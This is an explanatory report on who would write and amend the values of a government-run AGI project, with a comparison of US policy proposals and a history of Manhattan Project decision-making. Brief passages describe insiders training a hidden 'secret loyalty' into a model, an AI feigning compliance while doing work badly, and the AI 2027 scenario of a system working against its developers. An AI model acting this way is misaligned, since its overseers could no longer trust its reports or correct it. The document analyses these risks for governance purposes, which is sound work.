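# Who would set the values of a government-run AGI project

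## What is a government-run AGI project, and what does setting its values involve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and many researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Some officials, researchers and writers think private companies should not control this technology. They propose that a national government build AGI itself or take over the companies closest to building it, often on the model of the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

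A government-run AGI project is an effort to build AGI in which a state has final authority over training and use, whoever owns the companies involved. The definition is based on authority rather than ownership because a state doesn't need shares in a company to dictate what its models do, and holding shares may not give it any say. Setting the system's values means deciding what ends it serves, whose orders it follows and what it refuses.

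### The American bodies involved

Most of the proposals are American. The US president heads the executive branch and commands the armed forces. Under the president, secretaries run the cabinet departments. The president nominates them, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at will. The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. The Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Department of Commerce administers most controls on technology exports.

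Independent agencies are outside the departments. Some, such as the Central Intelligence Agency, still answer to the president. Others, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have several members with fixed terms, an arrangement Congress has used to give some regulators more independence from the White House. President Trump has challenged the legal limits on dismissing members of such commissions in court.

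In Congress, authorizing committees write the laws that create programs and set their rules. For defense, these are the House and Senate armed services committees. The appropriations committee in each chamber drafts the bills that supply the money. Either kind of committee can attach conditions, but a president can often begin work with funds Congress has already granted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a June 2026 executive order on AI relies on existing appropriations, which leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

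### From voluntary review to nationalization

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is at the mild end of the range of state control. It invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing, so on paper a company that declines still makes every decision about its model.

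Events soon made the word "voluntary" doubtful. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's model Fable 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement, which appears in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government later approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials finalized the review framework in August, but it was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026)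 examined it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. This veto power lets officials keep a model off the market but does not by itself let them rewrite what the model will and will not do, although a company that needs their approval has an obvious reason to listen to them.

Contracts can give the government more control over the system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A vendor can still refuse the government's terms. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets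 Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors after the company refused to drop two contractual limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on domestic mass surveillance.

How much control an equity stake gives the state depends on the votes that come with it. In June 2026 Trump, who had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, took up the idea of giving Americans a share in the AI companies, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for it. By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5 percent stake in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A 5 percent holder rarely decides anything. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 percent.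 Under the bill described in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder's support to impose one.

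Compelled production comes next. The state orders a company to do the work, for instance under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defense orders priority. At the far end, the state merges the leading efforts into one project, or buys or seizes the companies outright. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) studies a single project under direct US government control, which it places at the extreme of the range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" that would also seek unilateral control over AI development worldwide, and considers it unacceptably dangerous. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called his version "The Project". The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026).

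The state gains final authority once the company can no longer refuse a change to how the model is trained or used. Powers to review a model or veto its release don't go that far. Neither do ordinary contracts, since a vendor can give up the business and keep its rules. A half-public company may or may not be able to refuse, depending on its board. A compulsory order gives the state final authority if it covers the model's behavior as well as its delivery, and a merged project does so from the first day. Since none of this requires a change of owner, writers use "soft nationalization" for control that the state gains through contracts, equity stakes, security rules or emergency powers.

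Soft nationalization is also easier politically. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that a president can tighten export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without the approval of Congress, which formal nationalization would need. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* claims that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and that formal nationalization is not close. The claim about soft nationalization seems right for vetoes and contracts but overstated for training, where the companies still write their own rules.

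### Intent alignment and value alignment

Researchers use "alignment" to mean the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and the word covers two different aims. Intent alignment is making an AI system try to do what its operators want. Value alignment is making it act on values that are good or legitimate, even where its operators want something else. If an official asks for a list of journalists to put under surveillance, a system with perfect intent alignment would compile it, while one with value alignment might decline, depending on its values.

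If a government's system follows its operators, the political question is who commands it, because it will be as lawful or as abusive as that person. If it holds values of its own, the question is who writes them, because a small group of writers could bind elected officials. Intent alignment lets people correct a mistake by giving a new instruction, while value alignment offers some protection when the person giving the instruction is the problem. In practice, developers mix the two by training models to follow instructions within limits, so a real project would face both questions.

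The White House memorandum leans toward the first aim. It requires systems to be "steerable", which it defines as being able to have their internal behavior shaped to pursue a given set of objectives, and "controllable", which means that people can monitor them and take corrective action. But it also limits what an operator may ask for, by forbidding national security agencies to develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

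Both aims assume that training works. Hastings-Woodhouse considers aligning systems smarter than people an open research problem that may not be solved in the next few years, and Barnett and Scher expect loss of control by default if superintelligence arrives soon. If they are right, a project could settle every question about who has authority and still produce a system that acts in ways nobody chose.

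The two aims diverge in the hard case where a president gives an order that the system judges unlawful. Any set of arrangements can be compared by asking whether the system must carry out that order and who decides that rule. American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and does not excuse those who carry out plainly illegal ones. An AI system faces no court-martial, and its response to the order depends on choices that people made earlier, at several separate points.

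### Where values enter the system

Setting an AI system's values begins with a model specification, a document that sets out how the system should behave, whose instructions take priority and what it must refuse. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. At a company, employees draft the document and executives approve it. Whoever approves it gives the first answer to the test question, by requiring obedience, requiring refusal or leaving the case out. Under voluntary review, the company decides this alone. Under a government contract, the company and the government negotiate it. In a merged project, the government decides it and so writes a rule about its own conduct. The government could also classify the document, and most of Congress would then not know which answer it had chosen.

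A specification affects a model only through training. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the network picks up facts, habits of speech and attitudes from it. They then train it on examples of the conduct they want. Staff choose both the text and the examples, and what they leave out also affects what the model learns. If the examples show an assistant carrying out hundreds of official orders and never declining one, the model will probably learn to comply, even if the specification requires it to refuse unlawful orders.

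Next the model produces answers and graders score them. Human graders compare two answers and pick the better one, while AI graders score answers against the specification. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Someone must therefore decide how to score a refusal when the order in the exercise comes from the president. In a secret project, the human graders would need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can revoke. An insider who controlled the grading could also train in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, without changing the specification.

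Because instructions conflict, the specification has to rank the people who give them. Commercial developers generally put their own rules above the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and that business above the individual user. A government project would have to rank the president, a cabinet secretary, the project's director and a commander in the field, and decide where the law stands among them. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". If lawfulness comes first, the system needs some way of telling what the law requires, whether by its own reading, the attorney general's or a court's. These readings are most likely to differ in the cases where the test question arises, and a court may take months to rule. The system also needs proof that an order really comes from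 the president, which gives some power to whoever issues the passwords and keys.

Rules on refusal must also specify what the system does when it refuses. It might simply decline openly, or it might refer the order to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. It might also pretend to comply and do the work badly, which most safety researchers would regard as the worst option because operators could never again trust the system's reports. The rules also need a threshold for how clearly illegal an order must be before the system refuses it. A system that refuses whenever it thinks an order is probably illegal will obstruct lawful government when it gets the law wrong, while one that refuses only when the illegality is plain will carry out most disputed orders.

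Before an order can have an effect, an official has to approve that kind of use and connect the system to the data or equipment it needs. For example, a model willing to track protesters can't do so without access to camera feeds. At this point the test question applies to the official, who can refuse the approval or the access. The White House memorandum makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for lawful use, but the president can remove most of them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power over the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. However, her board would judge how dangerous a model is, and judging whether a presidential order is legal requires different expertise.

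Finally, someone can change all of this later. Engineers can retrain the model, replace it with another version, or edit the standing instructions it receives at the start of each task, which may take only minutes. If the system refuses a president's order, the president can order staff to remove the rule that led it to refuse. The power to amend therefore matters more than any of the earlier decisions, and a rule of refusal lasts only as long as somebody has both the right and the practical means to keep it in place. The memorandum guards against changes by vendors, but its public text doesn't require outside consent for changes the government makes itself.

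It also does not settle who judges what is lawful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, names four candidates in his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment: the company, the executive branch interpreting the law for itself, the courts and Congress. He considers the question unresolved and would give the authority to Congress. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability but thinks it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. He notes doubts about whether this White House does.

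## What have proposals for a national AGI project said about who decides?

The agencies under the White House memorandum get their models from outside vendors, who could resist a change to the model. A national project would have no such vendor, so its founders would have to decide who in the government approves the model specification and who can amend it. The best-known proposals date from 2024 and aimed to build AGI before China did. Later ones aimed to prevent a disaster or to give the public a share of the profits.

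### A merged project by 2028

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028 and that superintelligence will follow by about 2030. He calls his main claim descriptive, because he thinks officials who grasp what the technology can do will not leave it to startups. But he also argues that they would be right to step in, so the chapter is a proposal as well as a forecast.

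In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading labs would agree to merge (he puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doesn't expect the military to hire every AI researcher. Instead, the Defense Department might deal with the merged lab much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs, cloud computing companies and government might form a joint venture. He notes that this would leave more in private hands than with any previous weapon of mass destruction, since companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Under such an arrangement, company staff could go on writing the specification or officials could take over, and he doesn't choose between them.

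He asks for a "sane chain of command", by which he means that authority over superintelligence should run through an elected government, with its courts and laws, rather than through a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He doesn't specify who would be in charge below the president, so the project's head could be a general, a cabinet secretary or a civilian scientist. He asks how the checks and balances would work, but writes that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out".

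Congress would fund the project and provide some of the checks on it. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, says the country probably shouldn't repeat that, and suggests that key officials should need Senate confirmation. Senators would then have a say over who takes those jobs but no vote on the specification, and the president could still dismiss a confirmed official who refused to change it.

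Foreign allies would provide another check. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies, possibly modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the weapons against others without each other's consent. If a president needed Britain's consent before using superintelligence against another country, a foreign government could veto at least one kind of order. Aschenbrenner gives the idea only a few sentences, and it wouldn't check orders aimed at people inside the United States.

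Aschenbrenner's discussion of the system's values is almost entirely about control, meaning whether people can trust superintelligent agents to do as they are told. He imagines a project that must decide whether to delay its next training run by three months when its safety measurements have become ambiguous and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Whoever decided would be choosing how much risk of an untrustworthy system to accept, and Aschenbrenner asks only that the chain of command be serious enough to make that choice.

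He does count generals who refuse illegal orders among the existing checks on government. But in another footnote, he observes that a company head who attempted a coup wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Once AI does officers' work too, their cooperation won't be needed either, and the check he relies on will remain only if someone has trained the AI to refuse illegal orders.

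Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked them in May 2026 and found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for the project, although some of the deadlines run to 2028. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market. That moved the government toward the heavy involvement he predicted, but through a veto rather than a joint project.

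### The Commission's race

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Party leaders in Congress appoint the Commission's 12 members, and all 12 voted for the report. It first describes AGI as matching or exceeding human abilities in every cognitive domain, then adds that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

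Under the recommendation, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and give the executive branch broad authority to sign them. Congress grants most defense money a year at a time, which lets members revisit the terms at each renewal, and long contracts would reduce that leverage. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defense orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all their other work. Both measures would help a project get chips and electrical equipment sooner, but neither addresses how the finished system should behave.

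The Commission names no agency to run the program, no director and no oversight committee. The recommendation fills only part of a page, but on the same page the Commission proposes a task force on export controls and supplies the details that the AGI project lacks. The task force would report to the national security adviser, have its own budget and staff, and draw members from five named departments and the intelligence agencies. A related measure would have the Commerce Department inform congressional committees within 30 days of granting certain export licenses. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two commissioners the following February, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little intention of regulating AI.

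### An oversight committee in fiction

Two long documents from April 2025 give more space to who would be in command. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) spends about 26 pages on security, from data center hardware to staff vetting, then about five on the chain of command and one on who would own such a project.

The other document is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is fiction, but its writers worked out month by month who would hold power over the technology. A company called OpenBrain automates its own research and discovers signs that its newest system is working against it. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the press, the White House expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of several government officials and OpenBrain's leaders. The White House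 considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when employees protest.

The committee's first large decision is whether to keep using the suspect system, and the story has a different ending for each choice. In one, the committee keeps using it, and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, and the researchers build a successor that obeys people. The specification is vague about which people, but it seems to place the company's leadership at the top of the chain of command. Some insiders realize that whoever controls the system could control the country, and that a few executives and security staff could train a secret loyalty into it without anyone else noticing.

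The committee is part of a forecast, not a recommendation. The forecast is plausible in one respect that the policy proposals neglect, which is that nobody designs a constitution for superintelligence. Officials add seats to a company's management during an emergency, through a contract that needs no vote in Congress, and the committee inherits a specification that company employees wrote for a commercial product.

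### A bill and an executive order

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over any material needed for the program, which could include a system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A company that didn't comply could not release its system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

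The Hawley-Blumenthal bill mentions nationalization once, in a list of its program's tasks. The program must develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The bill would not itself nationalize anything. The secretary of energy would draft the options, Congress would receive a detailed plan within 360 days of enactment and an update every year, and any takeover would presumably need a further law. The bill names no agency, board or official to run a nationalized company. In its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomes the clause as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously.

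Congress has a larger role in this proposal than in any other proposal for government control. The secretary could change the computing threshold only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the new definition. The program would end after seven years unless it was renewed.

The bill bears on values because it defines what counts as an AI system going wrong. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that acts against the instructions of its "human designers or operators" or pursues goals they did not intend. Suppose a president orders the system to do something unlawful and it refuses because its designers trained it to. The system has followed its designers' instructions but not its operator's, and the definition doesn't establish whose take priority. The bill also lists a significant erosion of civil liberties as an adverse incident, so a system that obeyed an order to spy on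 journalists might produce an incident for the department to study too. The senators wrote these categories for a testing program, where such overlaps do little harm. In the charter of a nationalized lab, the same categories would leave undecided whether the system should obey an unlawful order.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

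President Trump signed the other text, the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on November 24, 2025. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", a comparison journalists and officials often make for AGI, but it does not set out to build AGI. It creates a computing platform on which the Energy Department and its partners will train scientific models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), gives the aim as doubling the productivity of American research.

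The order is still useful evidence because it is the only one of these plans that a government has put into effect, and it shows how a White House organizes such an effort when it acts alone. The secretary of energy carries out the Mission and may hand daily operations to a senior political appointee. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and issues guidance to keep the work "aligned with national objectives". "Aligned" is meant politically here: agencies' research should match what the administration wants. The secretary proposes at least 20 scientific challenges, the adviser reviews and expands the list with other agencies, and the secretary updates it every year to match the administration's research priorities.

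Those two officials decide what the platform is for. The secretary reports once a year to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director. The order requires no report to Congress, which influences the Mission mainly through funding. The order has provisions on vetting users, protecting data and assigning intellectual property, but none on what the agents must refuse or whose instructions prevail when two agencies disagree. This may not matter much for a system that designs battery materials, but a later administration could put more general models on the same platform under the same two officials.

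### Owning the companies

In 2026 the debate turned to ownership, which people on the left and the right took up for different reasons. Trump described his plan for federal stakes as a way to share wealth. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that companies could give up "pieces" of themselves so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". The partnership he described involves money but not votes. OpenAI's suggested public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, is also about money.

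Many of the critics argued about the same issues. Mike Masnick accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), and asks how the public would collect its share and who would bear the loss if AI stocks fell. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Adam Thierer opposes government ownership and control altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He complains that people have called for political control in every technological revolution, citing safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth. Wilkins and Tucker defend the stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends".

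Unlike Trump and OpenAI, Senator Sanders wants the public to have votes in AI companies as well as money from them. He told reporters that he would go further than OpenAI's chief executive by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". His bill applies to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and the fund could never sell its shares, so the public would keep its votes. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, reports that the commission running the fund would also choose people to sit on each company's board. The commission would have to work with the secretary of labor to promote goals including worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

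That list is the closest any official American text comes to a statement of values, but it binds the commissioners, not the model. To apply it to the model, a public director would have to ask for the specification, persuade the rest of the board to change it, and check that the training followed it. Boards seldom deal with such documents. The goals can also conflict, as when a product that replaces workers keeps a company solvent, and the commissioners would have to rank them case by case. Sanders's example of a decision worth stopping is one that leads to widespread job losses, which a board can block without reading the specification.

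Spencer Ackerman wants the state to seize AI companies and give their owners nothing. He wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) to correct readers who thought his October column had proposed a bailout. He calls the seizure "a sovereignty question" which "the people must win", and would use the Defense Production Act to carry it out. His earlier *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* starts from Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.

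Ackerman objects to AI partly because it is becoming embedded in what he calls the Security State, but seizing the companies under a defense law would initially put the part of the government he trusts least in charge. Bringing them under the people in a stronger sense would then require moving authority from the president to a body that answers to the public more directly.

The economist Peter Dorman starts from the disagreement over what AI should do. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), he proposes purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated purpose rather than for particular beneficiaries. Different trusts could pursue different priorities, with profit subordinate to each trust's purpose. This would make the choice of values explicit and avoid a single national answer. But the plan requires several AI developers, and a merged project would leave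 only one. Someone would also still have to write each trust's purpose and judge whether its model served it.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who would run it | Role of Congress | What it provides on the system's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A merged national AGI effort | An unnamed head within a "sane chain of command" | Money, checks, Senate confirmation of key officials | Human control; no author for the specification |
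| U.S.-China Commission, 2024 | A race to AGI with top defense priority | The executive branch; no agency named | Creates and funds the program | Nothing |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 (fiction) | A forecast, not a request | Company leaders and officials on a joint committee | No vote on the committee | A vague specification that seems to favor company leaders |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Compulsory testing and options for nationalization | The energy secretary runs the testing; nobody named for a nationalized effort | Receives yearly plans; approves changes to the threshold | Obedience to "designers or operators", unranked |
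| Genesis Mission order, 2025 | A national AI platform for science | The energy secretary and the president's science adviser | Grants money; no report required | Work "aligned with national objectives" |
| Sanders bill, 2026 | Half the stock of large AI companies | A seven-member commission votes the shares | Supplies the list of nominees; Senate confirms | Public-interest goals for commissioners |

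The proposals in the table mostly cover speed, security and money, with little on who writes the specification. None of the five real proposals gives anyone the job of writing or approving it, and only the fictional scenario considers whose orders the specification would tell the AI to follow. The Sanders bill is a partial exception on values, because its goals would give a public director grounds for demanding changes. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the energy secretary send Congress a plan, which could address who decides.

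Anthropic published a constitution for its AI in 2023, and OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner's essay, so the proposals' writers had models to work from. They may have regarded the specification as a technical matter for the project's staff. But if the law that creates a project doesn't assign the document to anyone, the job falls to whoever runs the project. The president would appoint or nominate every official identified in the real proposals in the table, from the energy secretary to the Sanders commissioners. Congress might fund the system, confirm some of its managers and read annual reports about it, and still have no vote on whether it should obey an unlawful order from the president.

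## Who made the decisions in the wartime atomic bomb project?

In the Manhattan Project, the model for many of these proposals, a small group in the executive branch decided what to build and where to use it. President Roosevelt and then President Truman headed that group. Congress supplied the money, mostly without knowing what it was for. But the presidents' subordinates made several of the choices that people now credit to the president, and some large questions never came up for a decision.

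### The policy group of 1941

On October 9, 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Vannevar Bush told President Franklin Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace at the White House that British scientists thought an atomic bomb could be ready in time to affect the fighting. Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated military science and answered to Roosevelt. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010), Roosevelt told Bush to find out quickly whether the country could build a bomb and what it would cost, but not to begin production without his approval. On Roosevelt's instructions, Bush then took uranium work away from the scientific committee that had been supervising it. Broad policy passed to a Top Policy Group of five men: Bush, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George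 Marshall, and Harvard president James Conant, who worked under Bush.

Roosevelt dealt with the group informally. When he returned Bush's next report in January 1942, he wrote "OK" and suggested that Bush keep the document in his own safe. Bush once asked whether the secretary of the navy should join the discussions, and Roosevelt smiled strangely and said, "No, I guess not, not now." The historian Alex Wellerstein, who retells the story on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks Roosevelt explained himself so rarely that his plans for the bomb will probably remain unclear. Roosevelt and Bush had talked at some length in October 1941 about controlling atomic energy after the war, but nothing came of it, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office of scientific information.

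Vice President Wallace first heard about the uranium research in July 1941, and that December he convened the conference that endorsed the new arrangements. Harry Truman replaced him in January 1945, and Roosevelt never told Truman what the project was. Aschenbrenner's remark that even the vice president did not know about the project repeats the common error of confusing the two men. In Groueff and Groves, a recorded interview, the general who ran the project attributed Truman's ignorance to "Roosevelt's attitude". Roosevelt evidently included people in the group because he trusted them, whatever office they held. As a result, Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after he became president.

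### Groves and the Military Policy Committee

Roosevelt authorized full production in June 1942 by initialing the cover letter of a report from Bush and Conant. The report described the plants, the organization of the research and a likely date for a bomb. Wellerstein points out that it never explained whether the government wanted the bomb for deterrence, a demonstration or a first strike, so Roosevelt's approval doesn't show which use he had in mind.

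The Army took over construction that summer. On September 17 it gave command of the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Bush, with Stimson's backing, set up a Military Policy Committee above Groves, with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. He hoped the committee would give scientists better access to decisions. The Top Policy Group kept authority over broad policy.

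The decisions put to the president in this period concerned money, plants and dealings with Britain. In December 1942, Bush's *Present Status and Future Program*, a report to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall, recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress for at least $315 million and give clear instructions on exchanging information with the British. Bush left postwar international questions for the president to settle "at the appropriate time". Roosevelt approved the plants on December 28.

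The Military Policy Committee had some control over what its superiors knew. According to its minutes from May 1943, Bush, Conant, Groves, an admiral and another general agreed not to report a new estimate of the project's total cost to "higher authority" yet, because it was too uncertain. They would look at it again in August. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, also with Groueff, Groves recalled very few written reports. The committee's members passed one around by hand, then an aide took it to Marshall in person, and Marshall had it put in a safe.

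Meanwhile Groves's own job kept growing. He told the television interviewer Fred Freed that he had expected only to build and run the plants (Freed and Groves, 1963). He ended up also handling intelligence on the German program, dealings with other countries, uranium supplies and internal security. Early in 1945 he suggested to Marshall that two officers from the general staff start planning the attack. Marshall asked whether there was any reason Groves couldn't do that himself, and Groves said there wasn't. By his account, that exchange was the only instruction he ever received about forming the war plan.

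Groves then appointed a Target Committee, told it what kind of city he wanted and approved its recommendations in advance. Wellerstein warns that Groves's later recollections are self-justifying and should be read with considerable skepticism. But Gosling's official history matches Groves's account of the extent of his authority. Gosling writes that Groves wrote the order to attack and jointly headed the group that chose targets.

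### Britain's veto

In August 1943, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, reached the Quebec Agreement, which Aschenbrenner suggests as a possible model for an AI alliance. It required each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb or revealing its secrets to anyone else. Britain therefore had a formal veto over an American weapon. No member of Congress had such a veto, and most of Roosevelt's cabinet knew nothing about it.

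Roosevelt made such bargains personally. After he and Churchill met again in September 1944, Bush complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had negotiated over postwar atomic relations with no technical adviser present except Churchill's adviser, Lord Cherwell. Roosevelt had set up a group to advise him on this subject but did not consult it.

The British and American governments managed their partnership through the Combined Policy Committee. At its July 4 meeting at the Pentagon, chaired by Stimson, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson said that Britain, which had a veto over the bomb's use, concurred in using it against Japan (Combined Policy Committee, 1945). The veto was never really tested, because Britain wanted the same thing as the United States. British officials were more hesitant about American plans to publish a technical account of the project,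 but they agreed to that too. By then an American advisory committee had already recommended revoking the requirement for British consent. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents, takes this as a sign that officials wanted unilateral control over the bomb even before it had been used.

### From Germany to Japan

The project began as a defense against Germany. Roosevelt approved the first uranium research in 1939 because he didn't want Hitler to be the only leader with an atomic bomb, and fear that Germany was ahead drove the project's expansion in 1941 and 1942. By August 1945 its purpose was to end the war with Japan, whose own atomic research no one in Washington regarded as a serious threat.

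The earliest known discussion of a target is in the same Military Policy Committee minutes of May 1943. The committee generally thought the first bomb would be best used on a concentration of Japanese ships in the harbor at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo. The others wanted deep water, so that the enemy would have trouble salvaging the bomb if it failed to explode, and they preferred a Japanese target because they thought the Germans would learn more from a dud. The argument was technical, and the men who made it were mainly occupied with plants and staffing.

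A month later Bush and Roosevelt touched on the possibility of using the bomb against Japan. Bush tried to explain that the emphasis of the program would shift if the likely target was Japan rather than Germany, but he noted afterward that he didn't think he had got the idea across. Roosevelt came closest to a recorded decision about use in September 1944, when he and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", who should be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered.

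By then the schedule had largely ruled out using the bomb against Germany. On August 7, 1944, Groves had told Marshall to expect a uranium bomb by August 1, 1945, and both men acknowledged that Germany might surrender before that. Yet Groves recalled much later that Roosevelt asked him in late December whether a bomb could be ready soon for use against Germany, and that he told the president it could not. If Groves remembered correctly, Roosevelt did not know which enemy the project was preparing to attack. The evidence is weak, since neither Groves's memo of the meeting nor Stimson's diary mentions the exchange.

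In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 23, 1945), Groves wrote that the bomb should be a decisive factor in winning the war more quickly and saving American lives, and that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". That may be true of target planning after May 1943, but Japan was not the reason Roosevelt started the work.

Nobody seems to have decided to change the project's purpose. In 1944, Allied investigators following the armies into Europe established that Germany was not close to having a bomb. This removed the original reason for the project, but work continued at full speed. Groves told Freed that nobody in a top position ever questioned that the United States would use the bomb if it worked. In a passage from his memoir reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he wrote that the country was at first in no way committed to using atomic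 weapons against anyone, but that this began to change once the Manhattan Project was under way at enormous cost.

### The Interim Committee

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. On April 25 Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing on the bomb, which lasted 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page report, and Truman complained that he didn't like reading papers. Stimson's three-page memo covered broader issues, including the danger that uncontrolled atomic weapons might destroy modern civilization.

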